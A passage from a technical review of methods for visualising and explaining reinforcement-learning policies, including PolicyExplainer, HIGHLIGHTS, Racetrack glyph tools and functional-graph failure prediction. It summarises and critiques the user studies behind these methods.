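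The method starts with a single region and fits its formula to the states and actions from 100 runs of the trained policy. It then looks for places where the formula does badly, with the help of the critic, the network that learned to estimate Q-values during training. Within each region, the program

1. selects the states that are more than a minimum distance from the centre;
2. asks the critic for the Q-value of the action that the formula recommends in each of them;
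3. keeps the half to four-fifths of these states with the lowest Q-values, depending on the task;
4. clusters them and makes the cluster centres the centres of new regions.

The program fits the formulas again and repeats the process, for 10 to 100 rounds in the experiments.

A low Q-value does not always mean the formula is bad, because some states are poor whatever the agent does. Suppose the policy's action and the formula's action both have a Q-value of 2 in one state, while in another the policy's action has a Q-value of 9 and the formula's has 6. The formula's action is as good as the policy's in the first state and 3 points worse in the second, but the program would select the first state before the second. Ranking states by the difference between the two Q-values would avoid this.

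Deproost and colleagues compared the method with a version that chose new centres at random, using 20 runs of each on four simulated tasks.

| Task | Return of original policy | Return with regions | Loss | Regions | Regions with random centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal around a pit | 15.2 | 13.5 | 11% | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 3% | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 161.8 | 154.8 | 4% | 55.9 | 152.0 |
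| Walking on two legs | 313.0 | 226.0 | 28% | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The random version needed about two to three times as many regions. Its returns were similar on the first three tasks and lower in walking, at 195.1. This suggests that the critic helps reduce the number of regions needed, although a comparison with equal numbers of regions would be more convincing. The minimum distance also strongly affects the number of regions. In the illustrated examples from the task with the pit, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.3 raised the number from 3 to 9.

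With few regions, a person can check the policy by hand. One Mountain Car solution has only three. In the middle region, which includes the bottom of the valley, the force is

F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567

where x is the car's position, v is its velocity, and a positive force pushes to the right. At x = −0.5, a stationary car gets a force of −0.64 and moves left. If it comes back through the same point at a velocity of 0.02, the force is +0.16 and speeds it up to the right. In the rightmost region, the force is always 1.

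The walking robot is much harder to understand. It has 24 state variables and four motors, so each region needs 100 numbers, and 117 regions need 11,700. Even if each region were drawn as a plain node, the graph would be larger than the size at which people had trouble following paths. Deproost and colleagues mapped the regions using only two of the variables, the robot's horizontal and vertical speed. Small regions clustered at certain speeds, but they found it difficult to say why, because any of the other 22 variables could have been responsible.

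## PolicyExplainer: a ranked list of states with their expected rewards

Merging makes a policy small enough to read, but it hides the states inside each node. A ranked list keeps every state separate and puts those that seem most worth checking at the top. Mishra and colleagues designed PolicyExplainer for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. It combines a ranked list with a projection, views of single states, and explanations of the agent's choices. Saulières includes it in a list of five visual toolkits, published up to 2024, for studying policies. The other four are debugging tools for experts.

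Before designing the interface, Mishra and colleagues exchanged emails with and surveyed three researchers who had each spent at least four years working on how to explain AI to non-experts. From their answers and recent papers, the team drew up four requirements. The first was the overview of states and their expected rewards. The interface should also show single states in a meaningful way, let users ask questions about the policy, and let users choose which explanations to see so that they are not overwhelmed. The survey did not include non-experts, the interface's intended users.

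### The overview panels

PolicyExplainer takes the policy, the states' features, the Q-values and the rewards from a trained agent. Two bar charts show how often the policy chooses each action and how often it earns each reward. A projection shows each state as a dot, positioned by its features and coloured by the action the policy takes there.

The ranked list shows 50 states at a time, from the most to the least critical. Each row has a horizontal line whose length shows the state's criticality, which is the best Q-value minus the average. A box beside it shows the state's value, with darker red for higher values and a label from "Very High" to "Very Low". The user selects neighbouring rows by sliding a fixed-width frame, called a brush, along the list, and the selected states appear in the detail views. To see more states, the user scrolls or turns to another page.

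The projection shows whether states with similar features share an action, and the list shows each state's expected reward. Neither panel arranges the states by value.

### Detail views and explanations

One detail view has a vertical axis for each feature and draws each selected state as a line that crosses each axis at the state's value for that feature. If the states have a physical layout, such as a grid, the user can switch to pictures of the states. Another view shows the trajectory from a chosen state to the goal as a chain of dots, coloured by action.

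A third view shows a row of squares for each state, one per action, coloured by Q-value. A border marks the action the policy takes. Users can click the bordered square to ask "Why this action?", drag from it to another square to ask "Why not that one?", or click an action's icon to ask "When does the agent do this?"

The answers come from a decision tree, which the program trains to predict the policy's action from the state's features. At each fork the tree compares one feature with a threshold, so the path from the top of the tree to an action gives a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, take this action". The program answers the three questions as follows:

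- **Why?** It shows the rule for the path that the state follows.
- **Why not?** It finds the nearest state in which the policy takes the other action, and shows the rules for both states.
- **When?** It finds the three paths to that action that cover the most states, and shows their rules.

The tree reproduces the policy's action in at least 99% of the states. Mishra and colleagues deliberately overfitted it to the training data because that data already included every state the tree would need to explain. In their largest problem, which has 10,368 states, the tree's rules could still give the wrong action for about 100 states.

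These rules describe when the policy takes an action but not how the action leads to reward. The "Why not?" answers also depend on how the features are coded. The program measures nearness as the straight-line distance between two lists of features. If a designer numbers Taxi's four stops from 0 to 3, stop 0 counts as nearer to stop 1 than to stop 3, wherever they are on the grid. The program may then choose a comparison that makes little sense to the user.

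### Why the robot carries one box at a time

The largest problem is StackBot, in which a robot on a 4 × 4 grid has to deliver two boxes to a goal. A state records the robot's row and column, the position of each box, and how many more boxes the robot can carry. The robot loses 1 point for each step and earns 20 for picking up a box, 350 for delivering one, and 500 when it has delivered both. It can carry two boxes, but its policy is to carry only one at a time.

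Mishra and colleagues describe how an imaginary user, Gary, could use PolicyExplainer to investigate a robot's policy. He selects some states in which the policy moves west and opens the trajectory from one of them. The robot, already carrying a box, reaches the second box and has room for it, but continues to the goal without picking it up. Gary finds the state where this happens and looks at its Q-values. Moving east, the action the policy chooses, has a slightly higher expected reward than picking up the box.

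He then asks why the robot does not pick up the box. Under one rule, the policy moves the robot east if either box is to the left of the goal and the robot has room for one more. Under the other, the robot picks up a box when it has room for two. The answer to a "When?" question confirms that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing.

Gary now knows the rule but not the reason for it. None of the listed rewards penalises carrying two boxes, and a second trip takes extra steps, so picking up the box should be worth more than leaving it. Mishra and colleagues say they trained the agent to be cautious but don't say how. The lower value could also be an error, because Q-values are estimates. Gary can't tell from the interface which explanation is right.

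The ranking also contributed little to the discovery, which came from watching a trajectory. A small gap between the two best actions does not move a state up the list. At 50 states per page, StackBot's list has 208 pages, so a user who read only the first few might never reach the state that mattered.

### What the ranking separates

The corridor with the pit provides a simple test of the ranking. We can add a second corridor, with cells w1 to w4, that has a wall in place of the pit. Stepping left from w1 leaves the agent where it is. The policy goes right in all eight cells, and a list ranked by criticality looks like this:

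| State | Criticality | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 8.65 | 7.29 |
| s4 and w4 | 0.95 | 10.00 |
| s3 and w3 | 0.86 | 9.00 |
| s2 and w2 | 0.77 | 8.10 |
| w1 | 0.36 | 7.29 |

States s1 and w1 have the same value and the same action but are at opposite ends of the list. A brush covering the top three rows of the full list would select s1, s4 and w4, which include the lowest and highest values. If we also added the reversed corridor, m1 would appear next to s1, although the agent has to go in opposite directions from the two cells.

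This happens because criticality compares the actions within one state and does not depend on how high its Q-values are overall. The ranking is useful for finding states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward, and it picks out the cell beside the pit, which the heat map did not. But the three researchers wanted users to find states with similar or very different expected rewards, and to do that, users have to compare red boxes across the whole list. The labels are only a rough guide, since two states labelled "High" may have noticeably different values.

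Sorting the list by value would put s1 and w1 next to each other. A scatterplot with value on one axis and criticality on the other would show that their values are equal and that a mistake reduces the expected reward much more in s1.

Long lists also contain near-duplicates. In the Taxi example, Gary looks at four states that differ only in the passenger's destination. The taxi has not yet collected the passenger, so the policy moves south in all four, and he learns little from the last three. A list of all 500 Taxi states would also include the 96 that never occur.

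### Choosing a few important states

Huang and colleagues, who introduced the criticality score, used clustering to avoid such repetition. They recorded 10,000 steps of a policy, kept the most critical 10%, and grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters by the activity of the network's last hidden layer. They showed people only the most critical state from each cluster. They also considered calling a state critical when the policy's choice of action is least random, much as CAPS does, but found the Q-values more reliable.

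They tested the ten-state summaries with 60 online participants and two policies for driving on a simulated highway. The policies crashed about equally often, but one had trained for less time and failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw each policy's critical states, randomly chosen states, or a one-minute recording. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in several situations. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy. They also rated the better policy as more trustworthy, but that difference was not significant.

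Another study divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups saw hand-made sets of critical states from the game Pong, and the researchers told the sixth only that the policy wins in 95% of cases. Trust fell sharply when one of the states showed the wrong action. It did not fall significantly when an important state was missing, although participants tended to take control somewhat more often. This is a concern for any list based on the agent's own Q-values. If the agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, its Q-values there may be nearly equal, which puts the state near the bottom. Users would then have to notice that it is missing from the top.

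Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, measured importance by the gap between the best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

They acknowledge that this score may be a poor guide when there are many actions, because an agent may never consider the worst one. If the agent in the pit corridor also had a "switch off" action that ended the run with a reward of −100, the importance of each cell would be its value plus 100. The cell beside the pit, s1, would then be the least important of the four, at 107.29 compared with 110 for s4. Best-minus-average would still rank s1 first, at 41.5 compared with 37.3 for s4.

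HIGHLIGHTS shows short clips because a single state may be hard to understand without the states before and after it. In the experiments, the program processed 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips, each 40 states long, around the most important states it found. Once it had five, a new clip replaced the least important one only if it was more important. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares a new state with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one, so a less important state can stay if it is unlike the others.

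Amir and Amir trained three agents to different levels and showed people clips from two agents at a time. Participants chose which agent should play for them and earned a bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. In the second, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds by a further factor of about four for the two agents hardest to tell apart.

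In the second experiment, participants were about as confident with random clips as with HIGHLIGHTS, although they made more mistakes with the random clips. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may not realise what it leaves out.

### The study of ten students

Mishra and colleagues tested PolicyExplainer with ten computer science graduate students who had little or no experience with reinforcement learning. They compared it with a text interface based on Hayes and Shah's 2017 method, which lists every condition under which an agent takes an action. Each student used both interfaces, and the researchers varied the order.

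With each interface, the students read nine explanations of the Taxi policy, three for each type of question. They told the researcher when they thought they understood one, and afterwards rated the explanations from 1 to 7. The medians below come from the rating counts in Mishra and colleagues' preprint.

| Measure | PolicyExplainer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for "Why?" | 39.7 s | 97.8 s |
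| Average time for "Why not?" | 58.5 s | 86.9 s |
| Average time for "When?" | 56.2 s | 55.8 s |
| Easy to understand (median) | 7 | 2 |
| Increased trust in the agent (median) | 7 | 3 |
| Easy to process mentally (median) | 7 | 2.5 |

The times for the text interface leave out trials that students abandoned because the explanations were too long and hard to follow. Mishra and colleagues do not report how many. The near-tie for "When?" may therefore make the text interface look faster than it was, since students probably gave up on the hardest explanations.

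The researchers compared the ratings with the Mann-Whitney U test, which pairs every rating for the text interface with every rating for PolicyExplainer, giving 100 pairs. Here, U is the number of pairs in which the text interface has the higher rating, with each tie counting as half. U was 0 for understanding and for mental effort, so every rating for PolicyExplainer was higher than every rating for the text. For trust, U was 2 because one student gave the text a 6 and four gave PolicyExplainer a 6, which made four ties. All three differences were significant (p < 0.005).

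The Mann-Whitney test is meant for two separate groups of people, but these students rated both interfaces. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because all ten students must have rated PolicyExplainer higher for understanding. If they had no real preference, the chance of all ten rating the same interface higher would be 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002.

The students clearly preferred PolicyExplainer, but their ratings are weak evidence that they understood the policy better. The published paper adds that students told the researcher how they interpreted each completed explanation, and that every interpretation was correct. This check is useful, but the interpretations were also correct with the text interface, so the only sign of better understanding is that students did not give up on PolicyExplainer. The researchers did not ask them to predict the agent's action in a new state. Ratings and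 performance can differ, as they did for the summaries in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*.

The higher trust ratings in the Taxi study are also hard to interpret, because all the explanations concerned a single policy. An interface that made people trust any agent, good or bad, would have scored just as well. Huang and colleagues included a worse policy, so they could check whether people trusted it less.

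The evidence for the overview panels is weaker still. The students used them freely for ten minutes and did not compare them with the text interface or any other overview. Their median rating of the interface was 6.5 for helping them find interesting states and 6 for its summary of the policy, but nine of the ten gave the pictures of single states the top rating. Two students said they liked the ranking by criticality. None of the tasks involved finding states with similar or different expected rewards, which was the purpose of the first requirement.

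Such a test would be easy to run. Participants could look for the state whose value is closest to a given state's, using a list ranked by criticality, a list ranked by value, or a coloured map. The researchers could compare accuracy and speed across the three displays.

### Three HIV researchers and 568 states

Mishra and colleagues also worked for several weeks with three researchers who study HIV and vaccines and had no technical knowledge of reinforcement learning. They communicated by email and video call. In joint sessions, someone familiar with PolicyExplainer operated it while an HIV researcher decided what to examine. These sessions could test whether the explanations made sense to the researchers, but not whether the researchers could use the interface alone.

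The agent could recommend either of two types of drug, both, or neither for simulated patients. Six measurements described each patient's state, including the number of infected immune cells, the amount of free virus and the strength of the immune response. All three researchers found PolicyExplainer easier to understand than the text and interpreted its explanations correctly. One noticed clear clusters and an outlier in the projection, and took the clusters as a sign that the agent had learned to give similar patients the same drugs. Another suggested replacing the Q-values with confidence values.

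The six measurements are continuous, so there is no complete list of states to rank. In the preprint, Mishra and colleagues explain that they kept the 568 most important states the agent had encountered, using the best-minus-worst score from HIGHLIGHTS. The interface then ranked these states by best-minus-average. This selection left out states in which the choice of drug made little difference, so the clusters do not show how the agent treats patients in those states.

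The selection also weakens the argument for overfitting the decision tree. The tree matches the policy almost perfectly on the 568 states it trained on, but a new patient will almost never have exactly the same six measurements as one of those states, so the tree's rule may not match the agent's recommendation for that patient. One could check this by sampling new states from the simulator and counting how often the tree and the agent agree.

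In the preprint, Mishra and colleagues name limited scalability as a weakness of the interface and mention video games with millions of states. At 50 states per page, a list of a million would have 20,000 pages. They suggest extracting or clustering the important states, or using projection. In the published paper, they also propose grouping states by concepts that people understand, but say that how to do this without losing important details of how the problem works is an open question.

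### Searching for states

Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020), in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*, had already built Vizarel, a tool that can handle larger collections of states. They wanted researchers to be able to check whether other states lead to similar outcomes to a given one. Vizarel shows the agent's stored experiences as dots on a flat map, and the user can draw a loop around a group of dots to see the distribution of its actions or rewards. Larger dots mark experiences where the estimated value is far from the target used in training. This alerts users to states whose estimates may be wrong, which PolicyExplainer does not do. Deshpande and colleagues demonstrated Vizarel on an example but did not report a user study.

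*RLInspect* (Kalra, Singh and Jose, 2024) also accepts continuous states and projects them with a version of PCA that processes the data in batches. Its maps show developers which parts of the state space the agent explored and trained on, but not the expected reward from each state.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search for the behaviour they want to see. In a driving simulation, for example, a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program translates the request into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded behaviour for matches.

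They compared this with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a fault-finding task. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students watched two clips of the fault, guessed what triggered it, and used one of the two tools to check their guesses. Four of the eight who could search identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched the ranked clips. Average scores, out of 3, rose from 1.0 to 1.9 for those who could search and fell from 2.0 to 1.4 for those who watched the ranked clips.

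The groups were small, and the first answer allowed several guesses but the final answer only one, so the score changes are only a rough guide. The students' comments suggest why ranking was less helpful. Those with ranked clips said they could not find the situations they needed to test their ideas, and the clips often showed the moments around a crash but not the event that triggered the fault. Gary would have had the same difficulty in StackBot if he had relied on the ranking.

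ASQ-IT can search only for visible facts, such as the car's lane and whether it is behind another car. Amitai and colleagues hope to add more abstract searches, such as one for "risky" behaviour. A search for states within a chosen range of expected rewards would be closer to what the three researchers asked for than PolicyExplainer's ranking is.

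## Drawing values on the track: Racetrack and other grid worlds

When an agent moves through physical space, a designer can draw each state at its physical location. The map then needs no projection, and a viewer who sees a sharp corner already knows something about the states around it. Teachers have long used such pictures for small problems. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes an influential set of student exercises from the University of California, Berkeley, whose software overlays state values and Q-values on a grid.

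However, the state usually includes more than location. The best action for a car depends on its speed as well as its position, and perhaps on the cars around it. Researchers have studied this problem with Racetrack, a pen-and-paper game that became a standard test for planning and reinforcement learning.

### The rules of Racetrack

The track is a grid of road and wall cells with a start line and a goal line. A state consists of the car's position (x, y) and its velocity (vx, vy), all whole numbers. On each turn the agent can change each part of the velocity by −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 actions. The car then moves as follows:

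new velocity = old velocity + acceleration

new position = old position + new velocity

For example, a car at (3, 5) with velocity (2, 0) might choose the acceleration (−1, 1). Its new velocity is (1, 1) and it lands on (4, 6). But the road is slippery, so the acceleration sometimes fails, and the car keeps its old velocity and slides to (5, 5). The car crashes if it lands on a wall or if the straight line between its old and new positions passes through one.

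*Tracking the Race* (Gros, 2021) uses a version of Racetrack for its experiments in which acceleration fails 10% of the time. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, crashing gives −50, and either one ends the run. All other moves give 0, so only the discount factor gives the agent a reason to hurry.

### A heat map of a failed training run

A state consists of a position and a velocity, each with two components, so a flat heat map of the track can show only one velocity at a time. Gros used such a map to investigate why some agents with a discount factor of 1 or very close to it learned to reach the goal and then suddenly stopped reaching it. Gros coloured each cell by the highest estimated Q-value of a stationary car there. The values fell towards the goal when they should have risen, so an agent choosing higher values would have turned back. Gros reports a similar pattern at all reasonable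 velocities.

Gros's explanation is that without discounting, a goal 1,000 steps away is worth as much as one ten steps away. Training therefore makes all the values equal, and the agent can no longer tell good states from bad ones. This explains why the values stopped guiding the agent, but not why they sloped the wrong way, since equal values would give a flat map.

### Three ways to draw nine Q-values

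The heat map shows only the best Q-value in each cell. *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* (Groß, Klauck and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that also shows the other Q-values. (Gros and Groß are different people, and both worked on it.) The tool is for engineers deciding whether a policy is safe to use. For each state, it draws a glyph, a small symbol whose shape and colour encode several numbers. There are three kinds of glyph.

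The Chosen Action glyph is a flattened raindrop whose tip points in the direction of the acceleration. Colour also shows the direction, which helps when the glyphs are tiny. The researchers preferred raindrops to arrows because a thin arrow has little area to colour. If the policy keeps the velocity unchanged, the tip points straight up out of the track, and the glyph looks like a black disc from above.

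The Directional Aggregation glyph has a similar shape but combines all nine actions. The tool first rescales each Q-value to a number ωᵢ between −1 and 1. It then multiplies this number by the action's acceleration aᵢ and averages the results:

d = (1/9) Σ ωᵢaᵢ

The glyph points in the direction of d, and its length grows with the length of d. An action with a negative Q-value pushes the glyph the opposite way.

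Groß and colleagues intend the glyph to show how certain the policy's decision is. Because the nine accelerations add up to zero, raising every ωᵢ by the same amount leaves d unchanged. The glyph therefore shows how the actions compare, as criticality does, and not how much reward to expect. In the corridor with the pit, the glyph's length would depend on the gap between the two Q-values, so the cell beside the pit would stand out.

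Averaging can also hide a strong preference. For example, there might be an obstacle straight ahead with room on both sides, so that accelerating left or right is worth 90 and every other action is worth −50. Left and right cancel out, and so do the other actions, so d = 0. The glyph is a black disc, just as it would be if all nine actions were equally good.

The Q-Glyph shows all nine Q-values separately. Eight spikes around the rim of a circle stand for the eight directions of acceleration, and a ring in the middle stands for keeping the velocity unchanged. A spike points outwards if the Q-value is positive and inwards if it is negative. Its length shows the size of the Q-value, and its colour repeats the same information. A grid pattern marks the action with the highest Q-value, which is the one the policy will take.

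| Glyph | Shows the chosen action | Shows the other actions | Shows the expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen Action | Yes | No | No |
| Directional Aggregation | Not always | Combined into one direction | No |
| Q-Glyph | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the Q-Glyph lets a viewer read off the estimated state value, which is the value of the patterned spike or ring.

### Many velocities in one cell

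The user chooses which velocities to display. With one velocity, each glyph sits in the middle of its cell. With several, the tool shrinks the glyphs and arranges them inside the cell by velocity. If the user selects all velocities from −2 to 2 on both axes, each cell holds a 5 × 5 block of glyphs. The glyph in the centre shows what a stationary car would do, and the one at the right-hand end of the middle row shows what a car moving right at speed 2 would do. This layout shows all four numbers of the state without a projection.

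The computer can evaluate far more states than a person could read. In the largest test, the track had 606 free cells and the researchers selected 121 velocities, from −5 to 5 in each direction. Evaluating ten policies took 3.2 seconds on an eight-core desktop processor. Groß and colleagues count this as 733,000 states because they count each of the 73,326 states (606 × 121) once per policy. On a smaller track with 233 free cells and 25 velocities, the ten policies took about a quarter of a second. Drawing the glyphs took no more than about 5 milliseconds per frame, even in the largest test.

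Even if the free cells filled a full-HD screen, each of the 73,326 states would get only 28 pixels, a square just over five pixels wide, which is too small to make out eight spikes and a ring. Groß and colleagues think users are unlikely to ask for every state at once and expect them to select a few velocities or one part of the track. The tool is therefore best for inspecting places that an engineer already suspects, such as narrow passages. The engineer could miss a dangerous combination of position and velocity elsewhere because the display doesn't rank the states.

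### Stacking policies

The same training procedure can produce quite different policies, so the tool can also compare them. It places each policy's glyphs in a separate layer above the track. The policies may come from different stages of training, different discount factors, or runs with different random numbers. Layers of flat Q-Glyphs with similar colours tend to blend together, so the tool darkens the gaps between them.

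In one example, Groß and colleagues compared a finished policy with a copy saved after 70% of the training. In several cells, the earlier policy made a stationary car drive towards the goal, but the finished policy kept it still. This is a serious fault because the car will never move again. Even if a slippery road makes the chosen acceleration fail, the velocity stays at zero. The Chosen Action glyphs make the fault easy to see, and the Q-Glyphs show that a tiny shift in the Q-values caused it by making "stay" the best action.

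Another example compared two policies trained with different random numbers on a track with several goal lines. One drove to the goal in the upper left even when another goal was closer, because it had found that goal first during training. The other generally drove to the nearest goal but stood still in some positions.

### Q-values below −1500

The rewards in these experiments were between −100 and 100, and each run earned at most one reward, at its end, so no true Q-value can be outside that range. The networks' highest estimates were only slightly above 100, but some negative ones were below −1500.

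Together with experts in the field, Groß and colleagues decided to clamp the values by default. The tool treats anything below −100 as −100 and anything above 100 as 100, then divides by 100 to get ωᵢ. An action with an estimate of −1500 therefore has the same spike and colour as one with an estimate of −100. The viewer can't tell them apart, even though −1500 must be wrong and −100 could be right. If all nine estimates in a state are below −100, the Directional Aggregation glyph becomes a black disc, however much the estimates differ.

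Impossible values are a useful warning about a network. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of the DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each. They clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount factor of 0.99, so the largest possible true value was

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

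Estimates exceeded this limit at some point in 61% of the runs that used basic Q-learning. Settings that led to impossible estimates generally led to poorer play. Some produced estimates of around 1,000 and still scored reasonably well, which van Hasselt and colleagues attributed to a roughly correct ranking of the actions. An impossible estimate therefore proves that the network is wrong about the expected reward, but only suggests that the policy is bad.

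The tool can also show the full range by dividing every Q-value by the largest absolute value in all the policies on display. This creates the opposite problem, because smaller values become hard to tell apart. If the largest absolute value is 1,500, a state worth 90 gets 0.06 and a state worth −50 gets −0.03. They differ by less than 5% of the colour scale, although the first almost certainly leads to the goal and the second may be about to end in a crash. A single bad estimate in one policy would wash out the colours of all the others.

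A better default would be to keep the clamped scale and give impossible values a separate colour. The viewer could then see the ordinary differences in value along the track and the places where the estimates have failed.

Estimates within the possible range also need checking against actual runs. *TraceVis*, an earlier viewer from the same group, shows the results of many simulated runs from every starting position and velocity. It colours and raises each cell according to how often the car reaches the goal or crashes, and draws boxes on the walls where the crashes happen. A cell with high Q-values and a high crash rate would reveal an error that neither display shows alone.

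### What 20 people found

Groß and colleagues tested the tool with 20 people who already knew about Markov decision processes and neural network training. They read a manual and spent one to two hours with the tool. The first questions were multiple choice and were about single policies, such as how good a policy was or where it was undecided. Participants chose the correct answers 84% of the time.

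Participants then looked for regions where a policy had become worse with further training. When the researchers suggested regions, participants identified 80% of them correctly. When participants had to find regions themselves, 95% of their answers were correct. The second task may have been easier because people could pick the most obvious region. The 95% figure does not show that they found every region that had got worse.

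Participants also chose which of nine discount factors they thought was best. The most popular answers were 0.95 (43%) and 0.99 (38%). The researchers considered both good choices, since 0.95 gives shorter routes and 0.99 gives policies that get stuck less often.

Participants rated stacked glyphs the most difficult. Most (55%) preferred the Chosen Action glyph, which doesn't show expected reward, while 30%, mostly more experienced participants, preferred the Q-Glyph. The Chosen Action glyph may suit a quick overview, because direction is easy to see even when the glyphs are small.

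The study shows that people with suitable training can use the tool to spot faults. It had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the glyphs work better than plain arrows or a heat map. As in the PolicyExplainer study, none of the reported tasks involved finding states with similar or different expected rewards.

### Adding traffic

Other cars make the display much harder to design. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) extends Racetrack with traffic, ice, sand and broken road. A navigation system sets the route, and the agent has to follow it without crashing. *PGTG* (Meyer, Kuntz and colleagues, 2026) presents this traffic world as a general test for reinforcement learning methods.

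In the original game, a cell and a velocity identify a state, so each such pair has one set of nine Q-values to draw. With traffic, the Q-values also depend on where the other cars are. On a track with 233 free cells, three other cars could be arranged in about 12.6 million (233³) ways for each position and velocity of the agent's car. A glyph could show the Q-values for only one of these arrangements, or an average that might match none of them. Gros and colleagues write that it is very unclear how to extend the earlier display to traffic. They suggest that future work could bring the Q-values back, but it would first need a way to filter the traffic situations.

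They therefore gave up on covering the whole state space and used recorded runs. For each recorded state, the program calculates the time to collision, D, which is the number of steps until a crash if no car changes its velocity. Suppose the agent is driving at speed 2 towards a car six cells away that is approaching at speed 1. The gap shrinks by three cells per step, so D = 2. The researchers call a state critical if D is 3 or less. This definition is unrelated to the criticality score based on Q-values.

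Each cell where such states occurred has a glyph with four rings, from D = 0 in the centre to D = 3 at the edge. The colour of a ring shows how many recorded states had that value of D. Users can filter the states by D, speed, amount of traffic and outcome, then click on a glyph to see the individual states and the runs they came from.

This display does not depend on the network's estimates, so their errors do not carry over to it, but it also does not show expected reward. A cell that the car often passes through will collect more near-crashes than an equally dangerous cell that it seldom visits, so dividing each cell's count by its number of visits would make cells easier to compare.

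### Classifying situations and finding them

Gros and colleagues tested the display with 68 students, split equally into two groups. One group used the full tool, while the other saw the recorded runs without the overview, highlighted near-crashes, velocities or actions.

In the first part, students had 20 minutes to sort given situations into seven classes, such as "critical situation, no accident due to luck". Those with the full tool did better on five of the six questions with reported results, but none of the differences was significant (p-values from 0.08 to 1.00). The paper's introduction still says that the tool improved people's ability to classify situations. The classes may have been hard to tell apart, since the paper itself describes one example as an unavoidable accident in a caption and as an accident caused by noise in the text.

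In the second part, students had 30 minutes to find one situation of each class and explain why it belonged there. Two experts marked the answers. Students with the full tool gave about 15% more correct answers than the other group and explained 90% of these correctly, a 22% improvement. The groups differed significantly in both the number of correct answers and the number explained correctly (p < 0.01).

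The display helped people find and explain situations, but there is no good evidence that it helped them judge a situation they were given. This fits the ASQ-IT results, which also favoured letting people search. The advantage may come largely from the highlighting, because several classes depend on whether a situation is critical. The full tool marks critical situations in red, while the other group had to work out which ones were critical. The study can't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the rings or the filters.

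### Drawing where each state leads

Q-values describe one decision at a time, so a viewer has to imagine where a series of decisions will lead. If nothing is random and the policy is fixed, every state has exactly one next state, and a designer can draw the whole policy as one arrow per cell. Dash (2026) used such maps in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* to study agents that learn to reach many different goals.

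The agents move up, down, left or right on a grid. A goal-conditioned agent receives the goal as part of its input, so a single network estimates a value V(s,g) for every state s and goal g. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for all other moves. After training, the agent always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest estimated value for the current goal.

The resulting map is a functional graph. Because the grid has a finite number of cells, any path that follows the arrows must eventually revisit a cell. Every path therefore ends at the goal or in a trap, which is either a cell that the agent never leaves or a loop. Cells whose paths end in the same place form a basin, and every cell belongs to exactly one basin.

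The agent's rule limits the kinds of trap it can fall into. Suppose it moves from cell A to B and then to C. A is also a neighbour of B, so C's estimated value must be at least as high as A's. Around a closed loop, estimates two steps apart can therefore never fall, and they can't rise either, because the loop returns to its start. A and C must then have equal estimates, so they are the same cell unless two different cells have exactly the same estimate. Without such a tie, the agent either shuttles between two neighbouring cells or pushes against a wall forever. In both cases, the trap contains a false peak, a cell with a higher estimated value than any of its neighbours.

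For one of Dash's trained agents, these maps differed a lot from goal to goal. For a goal at (3, 4), every cell led to the goal. For a goal at (4, 3), diagonally next to the first, most cells led to one large trap. For a goal at (7, 3), every cell led to one of several traps, so the agent never reached the goal. A single success rate for the agent would not show these differences.

### Predicting failure from the goal's neighbours

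Dash proposes a quick check, local goal support, that does not require following every path. It is the share of the goal's neighbours from which the agent steps onto the goal. If two of a goal's four neighbours lead to it, the support is 0.5. If none do, the agent can't reach the goal unless it starts there, because its last step would have to come from a neighbour.

Dash trained 20 agents in each of five settings and tested every goal from every starting cell, which gave 7,760 maps. The agents had 16 steps to reach the goal on the open 8 × 8 grid and 24 on the others. Dash counted a goal as a failure if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starting cells, and predicted failure if the support was 0.5 or less. Most agents used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates a state's estimate from the next state's estimate. Those in one setting used the Monte Carlo method,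 which updates the estimate from the return the agent received. The failure rates below are calculated from Dash's results.

| Setting | Goals that failed | Predicted failures that failed | Failures predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, TD | 52% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| 8 × 8, Monte Carlo | 74% | 91.8% | 86.5% | 84.3% |
| 8 × 8, TD, more practice on edge goals | 49% | 83.4% | 93.3% | 87.6% |
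| 8 × 8 with walls, TD | 53% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 12 × 12, TD | 78% | 93.9% | 90.3% | 87.8% |

The check works well in the main setting, where always predicting failure would be right only 52% of the time. Its improvement over that baseline is smaller on the 12 × 12 grid, where always predicting failure would be right 78% of the time. A stricter check that predicts failure only when the support is zero is right about every goal it flags, but it finds just 17% of the failures in the main setting.

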